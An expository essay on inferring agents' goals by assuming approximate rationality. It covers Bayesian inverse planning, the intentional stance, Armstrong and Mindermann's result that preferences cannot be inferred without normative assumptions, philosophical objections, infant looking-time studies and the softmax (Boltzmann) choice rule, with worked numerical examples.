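# Assuming approximately rational agents when inferring other agents' goals

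## Inferring goals from actions: the problem and its terms

Goal inference means using someone's actions to work out what they want. People do it all day, and engineers try to build robots and assistants that can do it too. Actions alone rarely reveal the goal, so an observer has to assume something about how goals lead to actions. Most formal models are built on the assumption that people act approximately rationally, which means that they usually take efficient steps towards their goals, given what they believe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, introduce the problem with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, then pauses, turns and starts running back the way she came.

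They offer three explanations. She may be moving erratically towards her original destination. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as dropping a letter in a mailbox, and be rushing off to the next thing. In an earlier version of the story, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe add that she might have realised she was going the wrong way, remembered something she had left behind, or seen someone she wants to avoid. All of these explanations fit what she did, and almost any stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires.

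The woman here is the agent, and whoever watches her, a person or a computer model, is the observer. Her goal is the state of the world she is trying to bring about, such as being inside the post office before it shuts. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, such as that it shuts at five. The planner is the rule, sensible or not, that turns her goals and beliefs into actions. The goal an observer infers depends heavily on the planner the observer assumes. An observer who thought that people run away from the places they want to reach would draw the opposite conclusion from the same turn.

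Inverse planning means running a model of the planner backwards, from actions to the goals or beliefs that could have produced them. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard model of theory of mind, the everyday capacity to infer other people's beliefs, intentions and knowledge from their behaviour.

### Bayes' rule for goals

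The backwards step uses Bayes' rule. For goals, Baker and colleagues (2009) write it like this:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term, the prior, is the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability of these actions if the agent has that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal after the observer has seen the actions. The observer uses the planner, and any assumption about rationality, to calculate the likelihood.

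Suppose that before the woman turns, an observer gives 90% probability to a single fixed destination ahead of her, 8% to a destination that is about to change and 2% to an errand along the way. Suppose also that the probability of her turning and running at that spot is 0.001 if her destination is fixed, 0.1 if it is about to change and 0.3 if she is on an errand. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.0009, 0.008 and 0.006, which normalize to posteriors of about 6%, 54% and 40%. The fixed destination falls from 90% to about 6% because it makes the turn so improbable. If there is a mailbox next to the spot where she stopped, the observer might raise the prior for an errand to 10% and lower the prior for the fixed destination to 82%. With the same likelihoods, the posterior for an errand is then about 77%.

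The prior also keeps the observer from inferring needlessly complicated goals. Someone who wanders a little on the way home from work could be running a string of tiny errands, one for each bend in the route, which would fit the path better than "going home" does. Baker and colleagues (2009) point out that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and that complicated goals can always be made to fit more closely than simple ones. Each complicated goal therefore starts with a lower prior and needs stronger evidence. If the same person goes a few blocks out of their way at the same corner and the same time of day, week after week, a stop for groceries becomes a good explanation, and a better one still if they also pass that corner on the way home from the doctor's.

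### A maze as a decision problem

To get a likelihood, the observer needs a planner that outputs probabilities, and the planner needs a description of the situation, usually a Markov decision problem (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the penalty or reward for each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier history.

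In the mazes that Baker and colleagues (2009) used, the state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the possible goals on a grid. The agent can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall does not block, and each move works as intended. The cost of a step is proportional to its length, so a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2, about 1.41. Standing still also costs 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep moving. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the route there with the lowest total cost.

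Suppose that in a small maze, goal A lies four squares north of the agent and goal B four squares east. A wall between the agent and B has a gap level with the agent, so the shortest route to either goal has length 4. The agent takes one step north. This step is on the shortest route to A, but if the agent wants B, the best it can do now is step diagonally back to its old row and take three steps east through the gap, for a total length of about 5.41. An observer who expects efficient steps will lean towards A. If the gap is closed, the way to B leads round the northern end of the wall. The step north is then on a shortest route to both goals, so it gives the observer almost no evidence about which one the agent wants. The agent makes the same movement in both mazes, but the routes available to it differ, which is why the environment appears in every term of Bayes' rule.

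MDPs can describe much more than mazes. Baker and colleagues (2009) give the example of golf, where the player chooses a club and a shot, each shot costs 1, and nobody can be sure where the ball will land. Costs can also be social. Chen and colleagues add an action's social discomfort to its physical effort, so an observer who sees two people bite into the same burrito can infer something about how close they are. They also note that in most tests of inverse planning, the experimenter fixes the possible actions and their costs in advance. Outside the laboratory, the observer has to work out what the alternatives were. If the food truck was about to close, sharing one burrito may have been the only way for both people to eat, which makes it weaker evidence about their relationship.

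### What the principle of rationality assumes

The assumption about the planner is called the principle of rationality, which Baker and colleagues (2009) take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under this principle, we expect agents to act efficiently towards their goals, given their beliefs. Readers easily take it to mean more than this.

The rationality assumption allows for suboptimal actions. In the maze models, the agent picks the best action only with some probability, and less efficient actions get smaller probabilities. Baker and colleagues, in the earlier paper, call this a "soft" version of the principle, under which agents often only approximate the best plan and sometimes do something unexpected. Without this softness, a single step that was wasteful for every candidate goal would give all of them a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule could not assign them probabilities. Researchers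 sometimes state the assumption more strongly than they apply it. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, write that people take others to "select the most optimal action to achieve their goal". But in their model, the likelihood falls gradually as the observed movement departs from the simulated one, so an imperfect path still counts as evidence.

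The principle also doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be true, or even reasonable. The standard illustration comes from Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. A student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck parked nearby, but he walks past it and round a building to a parking spot that was out of sight. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which had not come to campus that day. His walk was efficient given that expectation, even though the expectation was false.

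The student's mistake was reasonable, since he could not see the far spot. If he had looked straight at the Lebanese truck, still believed that it was Mexican and joined the queue, his actions would have been efficient given his beliefs, but he would have formed those beliefs badly. Baker and colleagues (2017) model the agent as having three separate parts: it perceives what is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs sensibly on what it perceives, and plans efficiently given those beliefs. The principle of rationality, as defined above, covers only the planning, although they use "approximately rational" for all three. The distinction does not arise in the 2009 mazes, because those agents can see everything and their beliefs always match the environment.

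*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small programming language, memo, as a model of how adults reason about other minds. One kind of statement in memo makes an agent choose options with a probability that rises with their value to that agent, and another gives the agent its own picture of the world, which may be wrong. When the second kind is removed, agents still choose sensibly but can no longer hold false beliefs, which shows that the two abilities can be modeled separately. The reduced language predicts that a friend will expect to find a pencil in a candy box that secretly holds one, the same answer three-year-olds typically give.

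The observer's own reasoning can also be good or bad, whatever the observer assumes about the agent. An observer can apply Bayes' rule perfectly while assuming that the agent is drunk. A hasty observer might ignore the agent's planning and guess that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards. Baker and colleagues (2009) tested this shortcut as an alternative to their models. Ying and colleagues doubt that people who judge a scene at a glance do as much computation as their own model, which runs many simulations. So people might well expect efficient action from one another without computing exactly what follows from that expectation.

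### Two standards of success

Whether people are rational is a different question from whether they treat each other as rational. Ho and Griffiths (2021) organise their review, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, around this difference. Forward models predict what a person will do from their beliefs and goals. Inverse models infer beliefs and goals from actions, and cognitive scientists also use them to describe how people themselves make that inference. Ho and Griffiths write that, as a description of human decisions, the assumption of rationality "turns out to be false", and psychologists have been documenting violations since the 1970s. People might still treat each other as rational, though this evidence doesn't settle whether they do. Baker and colleagues (2009) suggest that our picture of other people may be simpler than the people are, much as our intuitive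 physics is simpler than physics.

An inference about a goal can therefore be judged by whether it matches the agent's actual goal or by whether it agrees with what human observers say. The 2009 maze study used the second standard. The experimenters chose a goal for each path they drew, but they scored their models on how closely the predictions followed people's ratings.

Ying and colleagues compared an inverse-planning model's inferences with both the true goals and people's judgements. They made animations in which two simple shapes move about, push objects, and help or obstruct each other, and they assigned the shapes' goals from a set of 36. Two hundred people judged 100 of these videos, with 20 people judging each, and identified the right goals 78% of the time. The model's goal probabilities correlated strongly with the spread of human answers (r = 0.82). But when the two agents wanted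 the same object in different places, the model picked the right goal only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It tended to infer that one agent was trying to thwart the other, or that the two were acting independently. The margin of error on the 59% is wide (41% to 77%), so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a model can evidently correlate well with human judgements overall and still often be wrong about one kind of scene.

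The standards can also diverge because people miss available evidence. Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, recorded the wrist movements of 38 pairs of people as each pair played 300 games of rock-paper-scissors. A classifier given only the movements correctly predicted a player's upcoming move 47.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Opponents played as if they had read the movement correctly 39.2% of the time. This last figure is indirect because Keck and colleagues inferred it from the moves people played, and a player may have noticed a cue but decided not to trust it.

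Experiments that ask people directly to judge intentions from movement have had mixed results. In *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, observers judged whether a hand was reaching to pour or to drink, and they picked up most, but not all, of the information in the movement. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, people who saw natural grasping movements could not reliably tell whether the actor was grasping an object to drink or to move it elsewhere. A model that perfectly matched the observers in this second study would be of little use for inferring what the actor intended.

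Which standard matters depends on the job. A robot that fetches tools for someone has to be right about which tool the person wants. A robot that shares a corridor with strangers also has to move in a way they can interpret, so its designers need to know what people will conclude from its movements, including any wrong conclusions.

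## The argument for assuming rationality, premise by premise

The case for assuming that agents are approximately rational has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a planner.
2. An observer who wants one answer about the goal must therefore restrict the planners.
3. Approximate rationality restricts them in a way that predicts what agents will do in new settings, without new data.
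4. So observers should assume approximate rationality.

The conclusion is that observers should assume agents are approximately rational because the assumption is useful. People often confuse this advice with two other claims. The psychological claim is that people do assume others act efficiently, perhaps from infancy. They might do so even if the assumption served them badly, and an engineer might find it useful even if nobody had made it before. The philosophical claim is that being interpretable as rational is part of having a mind. If this is true, the assumption is more than a useful habit, because anything with a goal must be mostly rational.

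### Three explanations of a cup of tea

Suppose a colleague takes tea whenever the canteen offers tea and coffee. The natural explanation is that she prefers tea and chooses what she prefers. But she might prefer coffee and always choose the option she likes least. Or she might have no preference and follow a fixed rule of taking tea. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour can be reinterpreted in this way.

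They represent what an agent wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, a complete list of what the agent would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if together they produce the agent's policy. Three pairs fit the colleague:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the planner chooses | Result |
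|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Tea |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards | Tea |

A friend who wants to please her should bring tea if she is rational and coffee if she is anti-rational. If she follows a fixed rule, either drink will do.

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. More data cannot settle which reward function is the right one, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the entire policy. Other ambiguities about rewards are milder. Doubling all the colleague's rewards, for instance, would not change her choices, but it would not change which drink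 she prefers either.

A helper that assumes nothing about the planner has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function would make it lose at least half as much value as the worst possible helper could lose.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Most people would find it needlessly complicated to suppose that someone who always takes tea loves coffee. Preferring simpler explanations is often a good way to choose between hypotheses that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether it works here. They measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

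Given the simplest planner and reward function that fit the colleague, a very short program can recover her policy by running the planner on the reward function. Another very short program can turn the policy into any row of the table. For the fixed rule, it builds a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it is given. For the rational agent, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. For the anti-rational agent, it makes those rewards negative and has the planner pick the lowest. All three explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

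The trick with the minus sign works on any explanation. If a detailed, sensible account of someone's wants and weaknesses fits their behaviour, so does an account with the opposite wants and a planner that reverses them, and this second account is barely longer. How much longer depends on the programming language. Someone could rig a language so that the sensible account was very short and all others very long, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages that can express these basic operations briefly. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve this problem.

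They also conjecture that the sensible account of a real person is well above the minimum complexity, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. This claim is less secure, because they have no formal definition of a sensible account, and they note that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. Their evidence is the amount of detail the account would need. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of buyers' social security numbers influenced how much the buyers would pay for goods. A full account of these buyers would have to include the size of this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't need it, because even if the sensible account were the simplest of all, its mirror image would be almost as simple.

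Armstrong and Mindermann call all three explanations in the table degenerate, including the rational one. An observer who accepts the rational one infers the colleague's rewards directly from her behaviour, and so concludes that she wants whatever she does. If she reaches for the tea and knocks it into her lap, the observer concludes that she wanted to spill it. Simplicity therefore does not support approximate rationality, which requires the observer to separate what she was trying to do from what went wrong.

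### Weighing planners and being charitable

An observer who is unsure which planner the agent has can get the likelihood by averaging over the candidates:

P(actions | goal) = Σ P(actions | goal, planner) × P(planner)

As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the likelihood is undefined without the last term. But the observer only needs to give planners weights, not rule any out, so the second premise is too strict as stated.

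Suppose the observer starts out thinking that the colleague is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. The observer assigns 90% probability to the rational planner, 1% to the anti-rational one and 9% to a fixed rule, which is equally likely to be "always take tea" or "always take coffee". If the colleague prefers tea, the probability that she takes tea is 0.9 + 0.045 = 0.945. If she prefers coffee, it is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055. After seeing her take one cup of tea, the observer is 94.5% sure that she prefers it. A hundred more cups of tea leave the figure at 94.5%, because any planner that led her to take tea the first time would lead her to take it every time. The observer's confidence comes from the weights on the planners, so an observer who gave equal weight to the rational and anti-rational planners would stay at 50% however many cups she took.

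Philosophers of language had already met a similar problem. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. Suppose a man looks out at the rain and utters a sentence. He may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is sunny and be wrong. The interpreter hears the same sounds either way, and can make a strange meaning fit by attributing a strange belief to the speaker, much as an observer can make a strange goal fit by attributing a strange planner to the agent. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity: the interpreter should assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and then work out what the words mean.

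Charity is mainly an assumption about beliefs, whereas the principle of rationality, as inverse planning uses it, is an assumption about actions given beliefs. Both fix one unknown so that the observer can solve for the other. Davidson thought that interpreters had to be charitable. If an interpretation makes someone wrong about nearly everything, the interpreter no longer has any reason to think they have identified what the person's beliefs are about.

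### Predicting what happens next

The third premise is that assuming rationality predicts behavior well. This is the reason to prefer it to assuming that everyone is anti-rational, which would also give an observer one answer. The best-known version of this premise is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which he introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971).

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three ways of predicting what something will do. Under the physical stance, you work it out from the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. Under the design stance, you assume that it will work as designed, which is how people can tell, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. Under the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and you predict that it will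 use its beliefs to pursue what it wants. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume that the agent believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For people, the list of desires begins with survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment.

The intentional stance can give detailed predictions from little information. In Dennett's example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. Without any data about the journey, a human listener predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would need to track a vast number of particles, including those in another car that the driver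 brakes to avoid.

It is easy to make up a rational explanation for something's behaviour after the fact. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which might believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. This explanation correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. A rational explanation should therefore impress us only when it yields predictions we couldn't have made without it.

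The rationality assumption does better than the fixed rule on this test. Suppose the canteen moves the tea upstairs. The rule "She takes tea when both drinks are on the counter" doesn't cover this situation, so an observer who relied on it would have to watch what she did. An observer who assumes she is roughly rational, and has some idea how much she likes tea and dislikes stairs, can predict her choice. If she values tea 1 unit more than coffee, she will go upstairs if she dislikes the climb by 0.4 units and have coffee if she dislikes it by 1.2.

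However, prediction can't distinguish the rational tea lover from a mirror image whose rewards are all reversed and whose planner picks the worst option. The mirror image dislikes tea and enjoys stairs. With the smaller climb, tea is worth −0.6 to her and coffee 0, so she goes up for the tea. With the larger one, tea is worth 0.2, so she takes the coffee. The two versions make the same choice at every staircase. Predictive success is therefore a reason to use the rational model for prediction, but it doesn't by itself show what the colleague wants, which a robot needs to know when choosing a drink for her.

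Dennett's list of basic desires can supply the starting assumption. The mirror-image colleague would have to want exhaustion, hunger and pain. An observer who assumes that people dislike needless effort can watch the actual colleague take the short way to the stairs, conclude that her planner picks good options, and then infer that she likes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when they act irrationally, and neither observation nor a preference for simple explanations could have produced that agreement.

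This also explains an apparent conflict between Dennett, who thinks that radically different but equally good interpretations are a "practically negligible" worry for creatures as complex as people, and Armstrong and Mindermann, who construct several. Dennett counts only interpretations that obey his rules about what people ought to believe and want, while the theorem covers all interpretations. The argument for assuming rationality therefore needs another premise, about what agents are likely to want, before an observer can use it to infer goals as well as predict behaviour.

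### Attributing beliefs to irrational people

The philosopher Stephen Stich objects that much of what we say about one another concerns lapses from rationality. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), an essay from the early 1980s, he imagines a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Similarly, an astronaut might send a spacecraft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't miscalculate or overlook what it knows. Stich argues that if we described people only as ideally rational agents, we would lose the ordinary ideas of absent-mindedness, quick wits and excuse.

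He makes the same complaint about desires. His character Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that a taste will give him a week of painful hives, but buys the bar anyway. Another character, Brown, spends his holiday in the Nevada heat looking for a spider to add to his collection. Brown plainly wants the spider, though nobody would say he ought to. Lapses in reasoning are not rare either. Stich writes in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that much of what psychologists have found about human reasoning would appall Aristotle.

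One of Dennett's several possible replies is that natural selection favours true beliefs, so evolved creatures will mostly be rational. Stich, who pieces this argument together from Dennett's remarks, rejects it because selection favours useful beliefs, and false ones can be useful. An animal that avoids every food resembling one that once made it ill will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may live longer as a result.

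Another reply, from Dennett, is that one starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". He adds that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe. That is plausible for self-deception, but not for the lemonade stand, where it is clear what the boy thinks a quarter is worth. Revising downward is more promising, and the argument for assuming rationality requires only approximate rationality. But someone has to decide which revisions to make. Stich's expectation that the boy is bad at sums rather than at recognising coins does not come from the concept of rationality.

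In 1973, Richard Grandy had suggested where such expectations might come from. Under his principle of humanity, interpreters should prefer the account that makes the links among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar as possible to their own. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight. If the principle of charity means making people right as often as possible, an interpreter following it would take Paul to mean the hidden man. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would take him to mean the man in plain view, because anybody might make Paul's mistake about that man.

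Stich finds a similar idea in the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine, for whom interpretation means putting ourselves in the other person's shoes, faults included. Two of Stich's cases show how this differs from assuming ideal rationality. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. His data logically implied the danger, but only through a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. Otto has memorised that he must order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He says he saw the light, was paying attention and knew the rule, but it never occurred to him to give the order. Both men fall short of ideal rationality, but we excuse Oscar because we would have missed the danger too. Otto's lapse is so hard to imagine making that we look for a hidden motive.

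Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s, turns this into an account of how people understand one another. The observer imagines having the other person's beliefs and desires, works out what they themselves would then decide, and predicts that the other person will do the same. On this view the observer needs no principle of rationality and no list of common mistakes, because their own mind has the same abilities and makes the same mistakes. Stich and Shaun Nichols objected in the 1990s that people often fail to foresee biases they share, even though a faithful simulation should reproduce them. For example, people who choose their own lottery ticket tend to ask far more for it than people who are handed one, and most people don't predict this.

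Grandy's principle and simulation theory keep the first two premises but replace the third with one that restricts the planners to those like the observer's own. The new premise gives the same prediction as assuming rationality for someone walking round a wall. It does better with the boy's arithmetic, and worse with agents that are unlike the observer. For example, someone playing against a chess computer learns more by asking which moves are good than by asking what mistakes they would make in its place.

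### Rationality as part of having a mind

Besides recommending the intentional stance, Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is simply being a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts. If he is right, an observer runs little risk in assuming that a creature with goals is largely rational, because one that was not largely rational would have no definite goals to misidentify.

Dennett denies that this makes minds a matter of opinion. Suppose Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. Dennett also admits that more than one interpretation can fit a simple system. You can describe a thermostat as believing that a room is too cold, but if you wired the same device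 to a water tank, you could equally say it had beliefs about water. The more ways it has of sensing and acting on the room, the fewer interpretations work.

Dennett's account leaves out how the agent works inside. As Stich explains, two robots with quite different programs would have the same beliefs on this view if they behaved alike. An example from Armstrong and Mindermann suggests that the inner workings matter. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding can beat, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards in this hand but lead to the same call. The difference would show up in how she decided, which was either by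 calculating from the cards or by reading Bob's behaviour.

Dennett could answer that we could learn what she wants from other hands, such as one where she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work with a human Alice, but say that anyone who interprets her this way is already making many normative assumptions. They also accept that looking inside her procedure helps only if we know what its parts stand for. They and Dennett disagree about whether there is a fact about what Alice wants beyond the best interpretation of everything she would do. A robot designer can leave that question open and still find the assumption of rationality useful.

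### What infants expect of others

Experiments can test whether people do make the assumption, and some of the most striking are with babies. Researchers show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, then show changed versions and time how long the infant looks. Longer looking suggests that the infant noticed something new or unexpected.

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants animations in which one ball repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach another. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the ball either made its old jump or took the straight path. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. In a control condition, infants had first seen the ball make the same jump with the obstacle out of its way, so it had no reason to jump.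 They later looked about equally at the jump and the straight path. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports the same pattern in nine-month-olds. The infants seem to have predicted a new action from a change in the setting, as the third premise describes.

Infants also reason from actions to goals. In another of Csibra's animations, a small ball slipped through a narrow gap and a big ball behind it went round. Twelve-month-olds never saw the big ball catch the small one, but when the view widened and the small ball stopped, they looked longer if the big ball went past than if it stopped beside the small one. Efficiency also affects what infants copy. After watching an adult switch on a light with her forehead, most 14-month-olds did the same if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket round her shoulders.

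Gergely and colleagues took their 1995 result to show that infants treat the ball as a rational agent in Dennett's sense, with beliefs and desires. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, thought this claimed far too much. In their view, the infants had attributed a goal to the ball and expected a thing with a goal to adjust its movements when the path changed. They considered this adjustment motor competence rather than rationality. They added that if infants had to judge something rational before attributing a goal to it, nothing could pursue a goal irrationally.

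Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, gave up part of the original claim. They proposed that infants take a "teleological stance", relating an action to a goal and the physical surroundings without needing to think about the agent's mind. The infant expects the most efficient action that the real situation allows. On their account, children begin attributing beliefs and desires later, which lets them make sense of someone who acts on a false belief. So the infant results support an expectation of efficient action, but not yet the full principle of rationality, in which efficiency depends on what the agent believes.

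The early results also left open whether infants expect agents to keep their effort low or have simpler rules, such as "things go straight when nothing is in the way". *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) tested this with jumps of different heights. In the first experiment, a ball with a face jumped just high enough to clear tall barriers. Then a very low barrier appeared, and the ball cleared it with either a low jump or a needlessly high one. Neither path was straight, so the straight-path rule would not favor either jump. In the second experiment, the barriers always landed beyond the goal, so every jump was pointless. In the third, infants first watched the pointless jumps and then saw the low barrier land in the ball's way. Each experiment had 20 infants.

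| What infants saw first | What they saw in the test | Looking at high jump | Looking at low jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary jumps | Jumps over a low barrier | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| Pointless jumps | Pointless jumps | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| Pointless jumps | Jumps over a low barrier | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

The infants looked reliably longer at the wasteful jump only when there was a barrier to clear. The third experiment is the most informative because its infants had never seen the ball act efficiently, yet they seemed to expect efficiency as soon as it met an obstacle. That fits a general assumption about agents better than something learned about this particular ball. The samples are small, though. The difference between the first two experiments was just significant (p = 0.042), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.081) when one influential infant was left out. Liu and Spelke also point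 out that infants may be judging the length of a path rather than the effort it takes.

Three-month-olds can't yet reach for things, so they are a good test of whether infants learn about goals from their own actions. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) describes an earlier study in which infants of this age watched someone reach over a barrier to a ball. Once the barrier was gone, the infants expected a direct reach, but only if touching the ball had made it light up and play a sound. The paper's own five experiments were about which goals infants infer, rather than about efficiency.

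In the first experiment, an actor always reached for the same object in the same place. When the objects swapped places, infants looked equally long whether the actor reached for the old object or to the old place (22.0 seconds each). In the second, the actor had reached for the same object in two different places, and infants looked longer when he reached for a different object (13.2 seconds versus 9.5). In the third, he had reached to the same place whatever was there, and infants looked longer when he reached somewhere else (13.2 seconds versus 7.3). Infants showed the same preference in a fourth experiment, where the actor's arm had to take a new path to the old place.

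Woo and colleagues conclude that infants this young are open-minded about what reaching is for. In Bayesian terms, they begin with roughly equal priors for "she wants that object" and "she wants to reach that place". The reaches in the first experiment are equally likely under both goals, so they don't change the infant's beliefs, while the reaches in the later experiments favour one goal. Infants of six months and older already expect people to reach for particular objects.

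In the last experiment, the actor looked away and let the back of his hand drop onto an object. Infants then showed no preference (11.4 seconds against 11.6), so they were not simply tracking which object the hand touched. But the actor's gaze, the control of his arm and the side of his hand that touched the object all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them infants use to tell an action from a mere movement.

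## From assumption to likelihood: the softmax rule and what it commits the observer to

To use Bayes' rule, an observer has to turn "agents usually take efficient steps" into a probability for each action. The standard way is the softmax rule, which makes an action exponentially less likely as its utility falls. Researchers call an agent who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational because physicists use the same formula, the Boltzmann distribution, for the energies of particles.

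### One turn at a fork

Suppose an agent reaches a fork, and the observer knows that it wants either goal A or goal B. For each goal and each possible step, the observer first calculates the total cost of reaching the goal, which is the cost of the step plus the cost of the lowest-cost route from where the step leads. If the result of a step is uncertain, the observer averages over the possible results. In this example, the total cost of going left is 4 if the agent wants A and 6 if it wants B. The total cost of going right is 6 for A and 4 for B.

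The softmax rule turns these costs into probabilities:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of action) / Σ exp(−β × cost)

The sum runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the agent almost always picks the best one.

If the agent wants A, the probability that it goes left is exp(−4β) / (exp(−4β) + exp(−6β)), or 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). At β = 1 this is 0.88. If the agent wants B, the probability that it goes left is 0.12. After seeing the agent go left, an observer with equal priors gives A a posterior of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12), or 88%. An observer who started at 20% for A would move to 65%.

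For a longer path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the agent reaches two more forks where the wrong turn again adds 2 to the cost, and goes left at both.

| β | Posterior for A after one left turn | After three left turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.998 | Above 0.9999 |

Each left turn multiplies the odds on A by exp(2β), and each right turn divides them by the same factor. Two left turns and a right therefore leave the observer as confident in A as one left turn would.

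### Why an exponential?

Baker and colleagues (2009) used this rule for their mazes. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had used it to infer a whole reward function, rather than a single destination, from an expert's actions. Their formula uses future reward instead of cost, so it has no minus sign. They describe their version of β as the observer's confidence that the expert can choose good actions.

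The rule comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative chances of choosing two options should not depend on which other options are available. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*, it follows that each option has some level of desirability, and that the chance of choosing it is its share of the total desirability. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, the result is the softmax rule.

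Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows why the softmax rule should use an exponential function. Suppose the relative chances of two actions depend only on the difference between their values, and a route worth 1 less than the best is half as likely. A third route worth 1 less than the second must then be half as likely as the second, and so a quarter as likely as the best. Each further drop of 1 in value has to multiply the probability by the same factor, and only an exponential function does that. The argument needs at least three options. An agent that only ever chose between two could follow many other rules, provided that the better option became more likely as the gap in value grew.

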